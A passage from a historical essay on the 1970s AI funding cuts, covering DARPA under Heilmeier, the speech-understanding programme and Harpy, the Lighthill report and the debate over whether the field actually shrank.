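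Heilmeier gave his side in an interview, DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007). He recalled that AI "had the right name" and included some fine research, but was not contributing to national security. Researchers told him that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money. He complained that they wrote no reports from which he could judge their progress and sent no interesting proposals. His predecessors had stopped reading the orders that released DARPA's funds. Heilmeier read every one, and he asked each project the same questions, which became known as his catechism:

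- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- If it succeeds, what difference will it make?
- What are the risks, and what is the plan for reducing them?
- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

These are sensible questions, and an honest answer to the last one would have prevented some of the field's worst forecasts. They also favour work whose duration someone can estimate. McCarthy could have explained why common-sense reasoning mattered and what was new in his approach, but by 1974 he had decided that nobody could say when the necessary ideas would be found.

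According to Heilmeier, the dispute ended in a bargain. University groups worked with reasonable success on recognising individual Morse operators by their touch and on reading sonar traces, and DARPA continued to fund some basic research. Skinner also presents him as a mediator between the Pentagon and the laboratories. Licklider's message, written at the time, leaves little doubt that the researchers were the weaker party.

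### Moravec's memory of escalating promises

Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, blamed his colleagues. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that "many researchers were caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA had been much too optimistic, and what they delivered fell well short. They felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Moravec said people at DARPA then talked of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts "to almost nothing".

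This is one participant's memory, published about two decades later, and the part about DARPA's motives is second-hand. Heilmeier remembered nearly the opposite fault, that researchers expected money without making a proper proposal. The threat Moravec described also doesn't fit the flat AI budget that Licklider reported in 1975, though individual projects may have suffered that badly.

In May 1975 Feigenbaum, by then a professor at Stanford, wrote a briefing on the field's achievements that contains an apparent exaggeration. The briefing, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg reproduced in an appendix, describes a checkers program as virtually unbeatable "except by the country's top few players". If this was Samuel's program, its record against Nealey, Hellman and Oldbury did not support the claim. Feigenbaum's claim that DENDRAL was in the "world's champion" class for certain families of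 molecules was better supported. In a considerable retreat from the hopes of 1957, he also admitted that researchers had put general problem-solving "back on the shelf", at least temporarily, because programs needed detailed knowledge of each subject.

### The speech programme and its targets

The Speech Understanding Research programme is a good test of Moravec's explanation, because DARPA and the researchers had agreed on targets at the start. Roberts launched it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. Roberts recalled Pierce saying that it was impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

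Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. An advisory group under Newell instead recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a single restricted subject, with only a few speakers and no background noise. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* lists Licklider among the group's members, along with Raj Reddy of Carnegie, whose laboratory became one of the main contractors. Some members were therefore later responsible for meeting the targets they had helped set. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

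Carnegie produced the most successful system, Harpy. A program first combined the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of their words into one network of about 15,000 points, each standing for a speech sound. Every complete route through the network represented a permitted sentence. To recognize speech, Harpy divided a recording into short segments, compared each with stored examples of speech sounds, and looked for the route that matched best overall.

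Trying every route would have taken far too long, so Harpy used beam search, in which the program follows many routes at once and drops any that fall too far behind the best. For a small example with whole words, suppose that the only permitted sentences are "give me papers", "get new papers", "get the title" and "get the author", and that someone says "get the title" rather indistinctly. A lower score means a better match, and the program drops any route more than 4 points behind the best.

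| Words so far | Score | What happens to the route |
|---|---|---|
| give | 3 | Leads |
| get | 4 | Stays in |
| give me | 3 + 5 = 8 | Stays in |
| get the | 4 + 1 = 5 | Leads |
| get new | 4 + 6 = 10 | Drops out |
| give me papers | 8 + 6 = 14 | Loses |
| get the title | 5 + 1 = 6 | Wins |
| get the author | 5 + 4 = 9 | Loses |

A program that followed only the best route so far would have chosen "give" and got the sentence wrong. With a beam, the program can use later sounds to correct an early mistake without searching every route. The method is still a heuristic, because the program might discard the right route if its score falls too far below the best one at some point.

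Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had been in Newell's group, reviewed the programme in 1977 and compared its results with the targets.

| | Target of 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, with slight tuning for each | Five, with 20 training sentences each |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

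By these measures, Harpy met the vocabulary target and did better than the targets for errors and computing, although its five speakers only loosely met the target of "many". It was still slow. A computer that carried out 500,000 instructions a second would have needed almost a minute to process each second of speech. The computing target was set in the expectation that much faster machines would come.

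Its grammar made the job much easier. At an average point in a sentence, Harpy had only about 33 possible next words to consider. The system from Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm near Boston, allowed about 196 and understood only 44% of its test sentences. For a sentence of six words, the difference is roughly:

33⁶ = 1.3 billion possible sentences

196⁶ = 57,000 billion possible sentences

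The targets had called for an artificial grammar without saying how restrictive it could be, so the two systems took very different tests. Some researchers and DARPA managers later concluded that the programme had failed, while others thought that Harpy had met its goals and possibly exceeded them. The National Research Council traces this disagreement to a failure to work out the details of testing at the beginning.

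DARPA let its speech-understanding programme finish its planned five years and then declined to pay for a second five. In a popular account, DARPA had expected a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, felt cheated when the Carnegie program, Harpy, accepted only words in a particular order, and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. The date must be wrong, since the teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, and $3 million a year was the budget of the whole programme, not of Carnegie's part. The complaint about word order has some basis, because Harpy could not handle a sentence outside its network, but the agreed targets had allowed this. Some managers may well have felt cheated.

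Licklider later said the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device. His 1975 message supports his account of Heilmeier's attitude. Heilmeier had been very cool towards speech understanding and had only just agreed to consider it if there was a clear military use.

DARPA got more from the programme than it realised in 1976. Carnegie's other system, Hearsay-II, had separate modules for sounds, words and grammar that posted hypotheses to a shared store, called a blackboard, for the others to use. Feigenbaum's group adopted this design for interpreting sonar, one of the tasks on Heilmeier's list.

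An earlier Carnegie program, Dragon, had an even longer influence. James and Janet Baker based it on the probabilities of sounds and word sequences, without rules of English grammar. Harpy built on their work. The Bakers later founded a company that released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997. DARPA had resumed large-scale speech research in 1984, this time with tests that managers and researchers had agreed on beforehand.

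### Which cuts are certain, and why they happened

The clearest American cut of the decade was the end of the speech programme, which took away $3 million a year, mainly from Carnegie, BBN, SRI and the System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off. The National Research Council reports that DARPA also moved money out of robotics after a review by an American study group, and that this hurt SRI most because SRI had committed itself so heavily to robots. Some historians attribute this shift partly to the British Lighthill report, though the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that it "didn't affect this country". Formal reasoning at Stanford also lost funding. All these cuts hit the few laboratories that had benefited most from Licklider's system, and there is no good evidence that DARPA's total spending on AI collapsed.

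New management is the best explanation for the events of 1975 and 1976. In a message written at the time, Licklider named Heilmeier and his deputies as the source of the pressure. But the demand for military relevance predated Heilmeier. Congress had made it law in 1969, the Pentagon had less to spend on research as the war went on, and the computing office had been moving towards applied work for several years. The politics of Vietnam explain why basic research lost ground in mathematics and the rest of computing as well, which disappointment with AI could not have caused.

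Failed promises probably mattered less than is usually thought. The complaint in Licklider's message was that nobody could name a benefit to national defence, not that Simon's or Minsky's thinking machines had failed to arrive. The speech researchers largely kept their promises and still lost their funding. Still, a field with more to show for its money would have had more support in the Pentagon, and ten years of large claims probably made Heilmeier less patient. The usual date for the start of the winter, 1974, also looks slightly early for the United States, where the best-documented cuts came in 1975 and 1976.

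## The Lighthill report and British research, 1972–1983

British AI researchers depended mainly on a civilian funder, the Science Research Council (SRC). In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the whole field. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, quotes the request for a view of "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The SRC published it early the next year with comments by four other scientists, and the collection is now available as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). The report was the SRC's own idea, though writers often say that Parliament commissioned it.

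### Why the SRC wanted an outside opinion

The SRC was getting more and more applications for AI research, from such different disciplines that it thought it needed a general view of the field. One request was for an American computer, the PDP-10 (later the DECsystem-10), which most American AI researchers used. A British group without one could not run the Americans' programs. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for money to buy American machines, and that the SRC seems to have worried about the cost.

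Edinburgh was also having trouble with its own staff. Michie, who like Turing had worked at Bletchley Park during the war, started a small research group at Edinburgh in 1963. In 1966 a large SRC grant turned it into the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. He held the grant with two Cambridge scientists: Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory, and the psychologist Richard Gregory. According to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), Michie was looking for design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computer models to understand people.

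Gregory, who had handled much of the department's routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. The others fell out over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers, and the university considered giving Longuet-Higgins's group a department of its own. Other departments had grievances too. *What is science for?* (Agar 2020) quotes the sociologist James Fleck, who thought the AI researchers attracted hostility by getting so much publicity and doing so little teaching.

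Lighthill knew nothing about AI. He was an authority on the flow of air and water, held the Cambridge chair that had once been Isaac Newton's, and had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he held back a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it in a form that engine designers would understand. His view of research made much of the report predictable. Agar argues that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research stays close to practical problems.

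Agar also found in the archives that the SRC had steered Lighthill early on, so his report was less independent than it appeared. He worked on it for 39 full days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. One of the people he wrote to was Alan Cook, who was about to leave Edinburgh for a chair at Cambridge, and Agar suspects Cook could be particularly frank. Lighthill was open about the limits of his survey, which he said would describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. But the published version omits all his specific comments on British research, so its readers could not check what he had told the SRC about Edinburgh.

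### Three categories and the case against robots

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories and named them so that their initials spelled ABC.

| Category | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | To replace people in particular industrial, military or scientific tasks | Reading print, recognising speech, translation, working out chemical structures |
| B: Building robots, or the "bridge" | To mimic human abilities without doing a useful job | Machines with a camera and a hand, chess programs, programs that move imaginary blocks |
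| C: Computer-based studies of the central nervous system | To test theories about brains and minds | Models of the visual cortex, of memory, of how people use language |

Lighthill thought that advanced automation and the study of the nervous system both had clear aims and some respectable results. But automation was closer to control engineering, and the study of the nervous system to biology and psychology, than they were to each other. They formed a single field, artificial intelligence, only if something connected them. Work on robots was supposed to do this by producing general knowledge about automatic devices for engineers and working models for psychologists. He found that it had produced little of either, and concluded that the attempt to connect the two areas was not succeeding.

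The weak step in this argument is the assumption that robot building had no scientific aim of its own. Lighthill defined the category by its usefulness to the neighbouring categories, so a program written to find out how problem-solving works was bound to look pointless. He also included much work that nobody else would have called robot building. Seventeen years later Martin Lam, a British civil servant, defended the report in a journal debate with AI researchers. But in Sparck Jones and Lam's *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, he saw some merit in the objection that, in his words, the classification "mapped only too well on to the judgements".

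Michie complained that the classification was misleading. Yet Agar points out that Michie had drawn a very similar one in a 1964 survey of British computing for the SRC. It showed the field as a dumbbell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the central nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. The likeness is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have copied the scheme, directly or indirectly.

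Lighthill also speculated about why robots were popular, suggesting that men might build them to make up for being unable to give birth. As evidence, he said that most robots played games and stacked bricks, as children do. He admitted that this was highly uncertain, and it did not belong in advice about public money.

### What Lighthill found disappointing

Most of the report's evidence concerns researchers' promises. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" when its researchers started out, and that many of them admitted they were disappointed. Others had learned nothing from this, including respected scientists who wrote to him in 1972 about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000.

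On automation, Lighthill compared AI with what engineers had achieved without it. An automatic landing system using conventional control methods already performed better than human pilots, and the regulator had required evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI researchers had found even printed letters surprisingly difficult to recognise, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Lighthill cited the ALPAC report on machine translation, and called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Carnegie's Harpy, which came four years later, could not handle ordinary speech either.

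Lighthill's main success story was DENDRAL, the Stanford program that works out the structure of molecules, which succeeded because its makers had given it detailed knowledge of chemistry. Throughout the field, he saw that programs worked when people had put in a lot of knowledge about one subject, and that general-purpose programs disappointed. Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, told DARPA much the same in 1975, and this idea became the main one behind expert systems.

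Lighthill drew a harsher conclusion than Feigenbaum did from the programs' dependence on knowledge supplied by people. He thought the intelligence belonged to those people. The best chess programs played about as well as county club players in England, and he credited even this mostly to the human skill in the formulas that scored positions, with the computer contributing speed and reliability.

Lighthill judged robots with hands and eyes most harshly. They needed a great deal of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. He thought it would take formidable engineering to match what an octopus, let alone a person, can learn. He called the reports from laboratories around the world "disenchanting".

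Lighthill devoted a postscript to the "exceptionally good" thesis of Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about an imaginary table with coloured blocks on it. It could stack blocks when instructed, query ambiguous or impossible instructions, and answer questions about what it had done earlier. Lighthill thought the thesis had changed how psychologists saw language, by showing how much a listener has to know about the subject to understand a sentence. But the program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

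Lighthill predicted that the field would split over the next 25 years. Automation would merge with the industries that used it, models of the nervous system would merge with biology and psychology, and the bridge between them would lose prestige and then money. He refused to consider anything beyond the year 2000. His forecast was partly right, since speech recognition, computer vision and language processing did develop into specialities with their own conferences and methods. He also reported, and evidently shared, the view that nobody would build a general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The language models that fit this description appeared about twenty years after his cutoff.

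### The combinatorial explosion in numbers

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the field's disappointments: researchers had failed to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He gave no figures, but chess supplies them. A player typically has about 35 legal moves. If one turn means one move by one player, the number of different lines of play is:

35⁴ = 1,500,625 lines four turns ahead

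35⁸ = 2,251,875,390,625 lines eight turns ahead

A computer that examined a million lines a second, far more than any chess program of 1972 could manage, would take a second and a half to look four turns ahead and 26 days to look eight turns ahead. A computer ten times faster gains only

log 10 ÷ log 35 ≈ 0.65

or about two-thirds of a turn. Lighthill wrote that in theorem-proving the explosion was quickly cancelling out the advantages of faster computers, and this is how it does so.

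A program does not have to examine every line, however. Suppose that White is choosing between two moves, and that the program scores positions so that higher numbers are better for White:

```
White to move
├─ move A
│   ├─ reply 1 → 3
│   ├─ reply 2 → 5
│   └─ reply 3 → 4     Black picks reply 1, so A is worth 3
└─ move B
    ├─ reply 1 → 1     B is worth 1 at most
    ├─ reply 2 → (no need to look)
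    └─ reply 3 → (no need to look)
```

Once the program finds that Black can answer move B with a reply worth 1, it knows that B is worse than A. The other replies could only make B worse still, so it skips them and everything that might follow from them. The name for this method is alpha-beta pruning. Unlike a heuristic, it never changes the answer. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, the number of lines it must examine an even number of turns *d* ahead falls from 35 to the power *d* to about twice 35 to the power *d*/2:

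| Turns ahead | All lines | Time at a million a second | Lines with ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds | 2,449 | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes | 85,749 | 0.09 seconds |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 26 days | 3 million | 3 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion | 107,000 years | 3.7 billion | 1 hour |

Pruning roughly doubles how far ahead the program can look, and a tenfold increase in speed now gains 1.3 turns instead of 0.65. The time needed still grows exponentially, and looking sixteen turns ahead would take 52 days. The saving depends on guessing which moves are good before examining them. If the program looked at move B first, it would have to examine all six positions in the example. Chess programmers had to supply knowledge of the game to get the full benefit, which supports Lighthill's point about where the intelligence came from.

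Lighthill underestimated what pruning and faster machines could do together. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in May 1997, two months before the end of his 25-year period. At that rate, a search twelve turns deep would take about 18 seconds with ideal pruning.

Two mathematical results of the period gave firmer reasons for pessimism than anything in the report. A logical formula with 60 letters, each either true or false, has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of values. A program can easily check whether one combination makes the formula true, but trying them all at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for finding out whether any combination works would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the time grows only as some fixed power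 of the problem's size. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that the same is true of 21 other problems, including some in packing and scheduling that resemble Tonge's factory jobs.

Most computer scientists came to believe that no such fast method exists. If they are right, no program can solve every large case of these problems exactly and quickly. But Cook's and Karp's results, which Lighthill did not mention, are about the hardest cases, and a heuristic may still do well on the cases that arise in a real factory.

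### Whether AI had a subject of its own

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest of the replies that the SRC published. He proposed that the B should stand for basic research into what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether brains use them or they save money. He also gave a scientific reason for building robots, which Lighthill had not considered. A program that works on a tidy description of a scene relies on the person who prepared it. Researchers discovered how messy real images are only when they connected cameras. Shadows produce lines where there is no edge, and some real edges produce no line. A program has to use its knowledge of solid objects to guess that an edge is missing, then search the image for it.

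Michie made the same case with an analogy from Lighthill's own subject. He said that the robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel, and that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is the science of aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel. He admitted that the equivalent science of intelligence was still primitive.

McCarthy reviewed the report in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that the three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving in its own right. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead without studying either. This is the best answer to Lighthill's classification, but it doesn't show that the research was going well.

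The other two commentators were much closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with him. He doubted there were many general principles of intelligence to discover. Needham thought anyone who insisted on a middle ground between studying people and building useful machines could fill it by making machines do "complicated and useless things". He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, too vague for the SRC to have a single policy on.

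Longuet-Higgins held that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed a new name, "cognitive science", for the subjects it would enrich. Longuet-Higgins also wrote that he sympathized with Sutherland's idea of basic research, so Bushell goes a little too far in placing him firmly on Lighthill's side. But he worked in Michie's department and used his reply to mock the case for machine intelligence in a recent SRC review, so it must have been obvious to everyone at the SRC that Edinburgh was divided.

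### Disputes about the evidence

Sutherland claimed that basic AI research had contributed far more to neighbouring fields than it had taken from them, above all programming languages that let a person write a complicated program without keeping track of every detail. Needham replied that many of the ideas were older than AI or had come from elsewhere. Sutherland had presented as a recent insight the idea that a program can't finish with grammar before it starts on meaning, but Needham had first heard it in about 1957 from people working on language. Needham also defended machine translation, which had failed as a technology but which he thought had taught people a good deal.

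McCarthy had a good reply to the example of automatic landing. The system relied on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing without radio on a dirt strip with potholes and perhaps some cows would require AI, and he conceded that AI was not nearly ready for such problems. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. When a program lost, it had usually failed to examine the right line of play, so the choice of lines mattered more than the scoring formula. The first chess programmers had made the same mistake as Lighthill and learned otherwise only through experiments.

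Sutherland and McCarthy both said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had heuristics to reduce it. They were right, as Minsky's article in "Computers and Thought" shows. But researchers had not overcome it, and Sutherland admitted that nobody yet saw how to get a program to create its own heuristics. He thought nobody could yet say how far the existing methods would go. He called Lighthill's pessimism almost an act of faith, which could also have been said of the optimists' confidence.

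In his review of the report, McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", then listed the field's real faults. One was the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what anyone can learn from it. He also criticized the inventors of general schemes such as GPS for publishing predictions that depended on the scheme being right. Overall, he judged AI "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical ones. He also mentioned a £250 bet that computers would play much better chess by 1978, which he later lost to the Scottish chess master David Levy.

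Michie's other complaints were about procedure. He said that Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Minsky and the other leading Americans as sources because he had read their work, but had not asked for their opinions. Yet the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie also implied that Lighthill, whose report condemned robotics, had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot.

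Sutherland's reply, though friendly, may have done Edinburgh as much harm as Lighthill's hostile report. He wrote that Britain had little first-class basic research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He therefore advised Britain to send students to America, attract some Americans, and buy a PDP-10 before spending a large sum, such as £1 million. Michie agreed about the computer. On British standards, he said it was not for him to defend his own laboratory, and referred readers to a favourable assessment by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute.

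### The televised debate of 1973

Agar reports that Nilsson and ten others from four American institutions wrote to Flowers in May 1973, and that Charles Rosen, who had led the work on Shakey, wrote to him in June. That summer McCarthy came to London to debate Lighthill on camera.

In the BBC series *Controversy*, a scientist defended a provocative thesis against a panel of opponents in the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution, before an audience that could ask questions. Cole (2017) describes it as an early experiment in letting the public see scientists disagree. Lighthill's programme was titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, and his opponents were Michie, McCarthy and Gregory, who had left Edinburgh three years before. Edinburgh's page about the recording, AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), dates the debate to June, while the Bodleian Libraries'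 catalogue entry for letters about the programme, *Lighthill*, dates it to July.

McCarthy's notes for the debate survive as *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973). He planned to call chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence, a simple subject that makes experiments quick, and to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He thought it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI than the people who build robots. He also conceded that the public could fairly complain about unexplained feats, a complaint he also made in his review.

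The broadcast left out the exchange that McCarthy remembered best. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He was "completely floored" when Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. In a letter to the producer soon after the broadcast, McCarthy (1974) gave a milder version, in which Lighthill said that hydrodynamics was "to some extent played out". This earlier account is probably closer to what Lighthill said. In either version, McCarthy had a fair point that viewers could have judged Lighthill's pessimism about AI better if they had known that he was also pessimistic about his own subject. McCarthy otherwise thought the editing was fair.

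### Which British groups lost and which continued

The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted almost a decade among British academics and at the SRC. Bushell writes that money for basic research dried up quickly. Williams and colleagues call the years after the report a lean time, and note that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979.

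Michie lost the most. In 1974 the university created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, and put Michie in a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year. The report probably hastened these changes, but Gregory had left and the others had fallen out before Lighthill wrote it.

Much research continued regardless. Edinburgh's robot Freddy II, which belonged to the category Lighthill had condemned, ran from 1973 to 1976. It used a camera to identify wooden parts in a heap, moved any that hid others, and assembled a toy. Meltzer's group had attracted Robert Kowalski, whose work on logic helped produce the programming language Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, much like those about parents and grandparents in the first section, and the computer works out what follows from them. In 1977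 a team from Edinburgh described a Prolog system for the DECsystem-10, so researchers there evidently had access to the American machine by then. The department also developed one of the world's first undergraduate courses in AI.

The study of minds and brains, which Lighthill approved of, also continued. He had been kinder to neural networks than Minsky or the editors of "Computers and Thought", because he saw potential value in studying which types could store memories or generalise. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Longuet-Higgins's students at Edinburgh, finished a thesis on computer vision in 1977 and later helped to popularise backpropagation. British AI lost money, staff and standing after 1973, but some of its most influential work dates from the supposed winter.

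### The reassessment of 1982 and the Alvey programme

Official opinion of AI changed within a decade. In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting to review "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a broad term for programs that apply stored knowledge, including expert systems. A month later Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a report on British AI that called for a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Needham's support was notable because he had agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

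The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project made the matter urgent for Britain. Japan planned to build computers for reasoning with stored knowledge, and had chosen logic programming of the kind that Edinburgh had helped to develop. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme was to spend about £350 million over five years, with some £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. Companies and universities worked together on microchips, software engineering, computers that were easier to use, and knowledge-based systems. Edinburgh's AI department expanded rapidly with the new money. Michie did not return to run it, and in 1983 he co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

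The new chairman of the research council, John Kingman, sent the 1982 reassessment to Lighthill, who was unrepentant. In a letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because it had let the university reorganise while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He accused his critics of wanting AI to dabble in the already prospering neurosciences at the expense of British industry, which was doing less well. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

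He had some grounds for this. The programs that revived the field relied on detailed knowledge of narrow subjects, and the Alvey programme tied research to industry, as he would have wished. McCarthy objected in 1990 that Alvey's planners, like Lighthill, had ignored the science. But Lighthill's claim to have helped Edinburgh is hard to reconcile with a department of four academics. The claim also suggests that he, at least, saw Michie's removal as one of the report's benefits.

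Lam defended the SRC's choice of an outsider by arguing that somebody has to advise officials on spending public money, and "surely not the very insiders who are arguing their case". He thought it impossible to test whether British AI would have thrived without Lighthill. In reply to Lam's original article, the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones wrote that critics forgot how few people worked on AI. In 1990 Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Given this, she was more surprised that AI had made so much progress than depressed that it had made so little. Lam answered that students had flocked to molecular biology because it delivered results.

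### Whether the report also caused cuts abroad

Alan Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blames the report for a drastic reduction in funding "not just in the UK, but across the World". He joined Edinburgh in 1971 and is an excellent witness to events there, but the evidence that the report reduced funding in other countries is thin. Congress had demanded military relevance two years before Flowers approached Lighthill, and the clearest American cuts followed Heilmeier's arrival at DARPA. Japan was moving in the opposite direction, and Lighthill himself mentioned a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly.

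McCarthy had good reason to resent the report, but he did not blame Lighthill for the funding his own laboratory lost in 1975. In 1990 he attributed the American turn towards short-range projects to the Mansfield Amendment, and supposed that the report had done little harm "except to the British competitive position". DARPA would very probably have made the same cuts without the report, though it may have given the agency's managers another argument against robotics. Rosen's letter to Flowers suggests that some Americans were worried about the report's influence.

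## Whether the field shrank in the 1970s

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories struggled after 1973, but denies that the field as a whole did. He suspects that counts of students, researchers, conference attendees and papers would show AI growing steadily into an ordinary academic discipline in the 1970s. So far he has figures for only some of these.

### Haigh's evidence of growth

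He relies mainly on membership figures for SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. AI enthusiasts founded SIGART in 1966, and its newsletter carried news and research summaries. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it.

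The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. One ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART in 1978, which implies that the ACM had about 38,500 members that year and at least 25,700 in 1969. SIGART had about 620 members in 1969, or at most about one in forty ACM members.

AI clearly gained ground among people who worked with computers, but their interest didn't necessarily bring funding, and most of the new members may never have done any AI research. SIGART's bulletin later divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. In the membership figures, a programmer who joined out of curiosity counts the same as a researcher such as Minsky. Computing was also expanding fast, and American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science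 in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a rise of about 20% a year. Some of SIGART's growth probably came from these graduates, but that doesn't explain why it grew so much faster than the ACM.

Haigh's second source is Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a huge collection of digitised books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply. A book that attacks AI raises the count as much as one that praises it, and several critics published books in those years. Some writers may also have moved to the newer term without changing their subject. The count is an especially poor guide to funding, since the phrase stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s, just when ARPA's support was growing.

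Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. McCorduck, whose history Haigh cites for this figure, compared it with the ten pioneers of 1956. A comparison across 21 years can't show whether the field grew or shrank after 1973. McCorduck was also struck by how few laboratories dominated the programme. Six of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those two.

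Counts of published research would be better evidence. *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?* (2015) includes a count of AI papers in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. The number rose gradually from a few dozen a year in the mid-1960s to almost 17,000 in 2006. This fits Haigh's account, but such a broad trend could easily hide a few bad years.

The best evidence that AI was becoming an established discipline comes from teaching. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's sequel in Communications of the ACM, compares the courses that the ACM recommended to universities. In 1968 the ACM listed AI as an advanced option, mainly for master's students, and suggested that the teacher survey "various cases of accomplishment" because the course was essentially descriptive. The 1978 recommendations had an AI option with specific topics, including search and the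 representation of knowledge, and put the AI language LISP into a core course. Haigh also found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, about one a year, which would be unusual for a dying subject.

### Who had a winter

The evidence for a winter mostly concerns particular groups. DARPA ended the speech programme and cut funding for robotics and formal reasoning. Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot, turned to expert systems when ARPA stopped funding the robot. After Newell and Simon shared the Turing Award for 1975, no AI researcher won it again until 1994. That suggests a loss of prestige, although awards usually come years after the work.

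Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that British academics lost confidence in AI for a decade. Later accounts repeat his judgement but do little to confirm it. The introduction to the online *Lighthill 1973 Report* has nearly the same wording, and Williams and colleagues say they based their chronology heavily on his. Howe also records that the department began undergraduate teaching in 1974 and added an introductory course in 1978. So even at Edinburgh, the centre of the British winter, AI was gaining a place in undergraduate teaching while it lost research money and standing.

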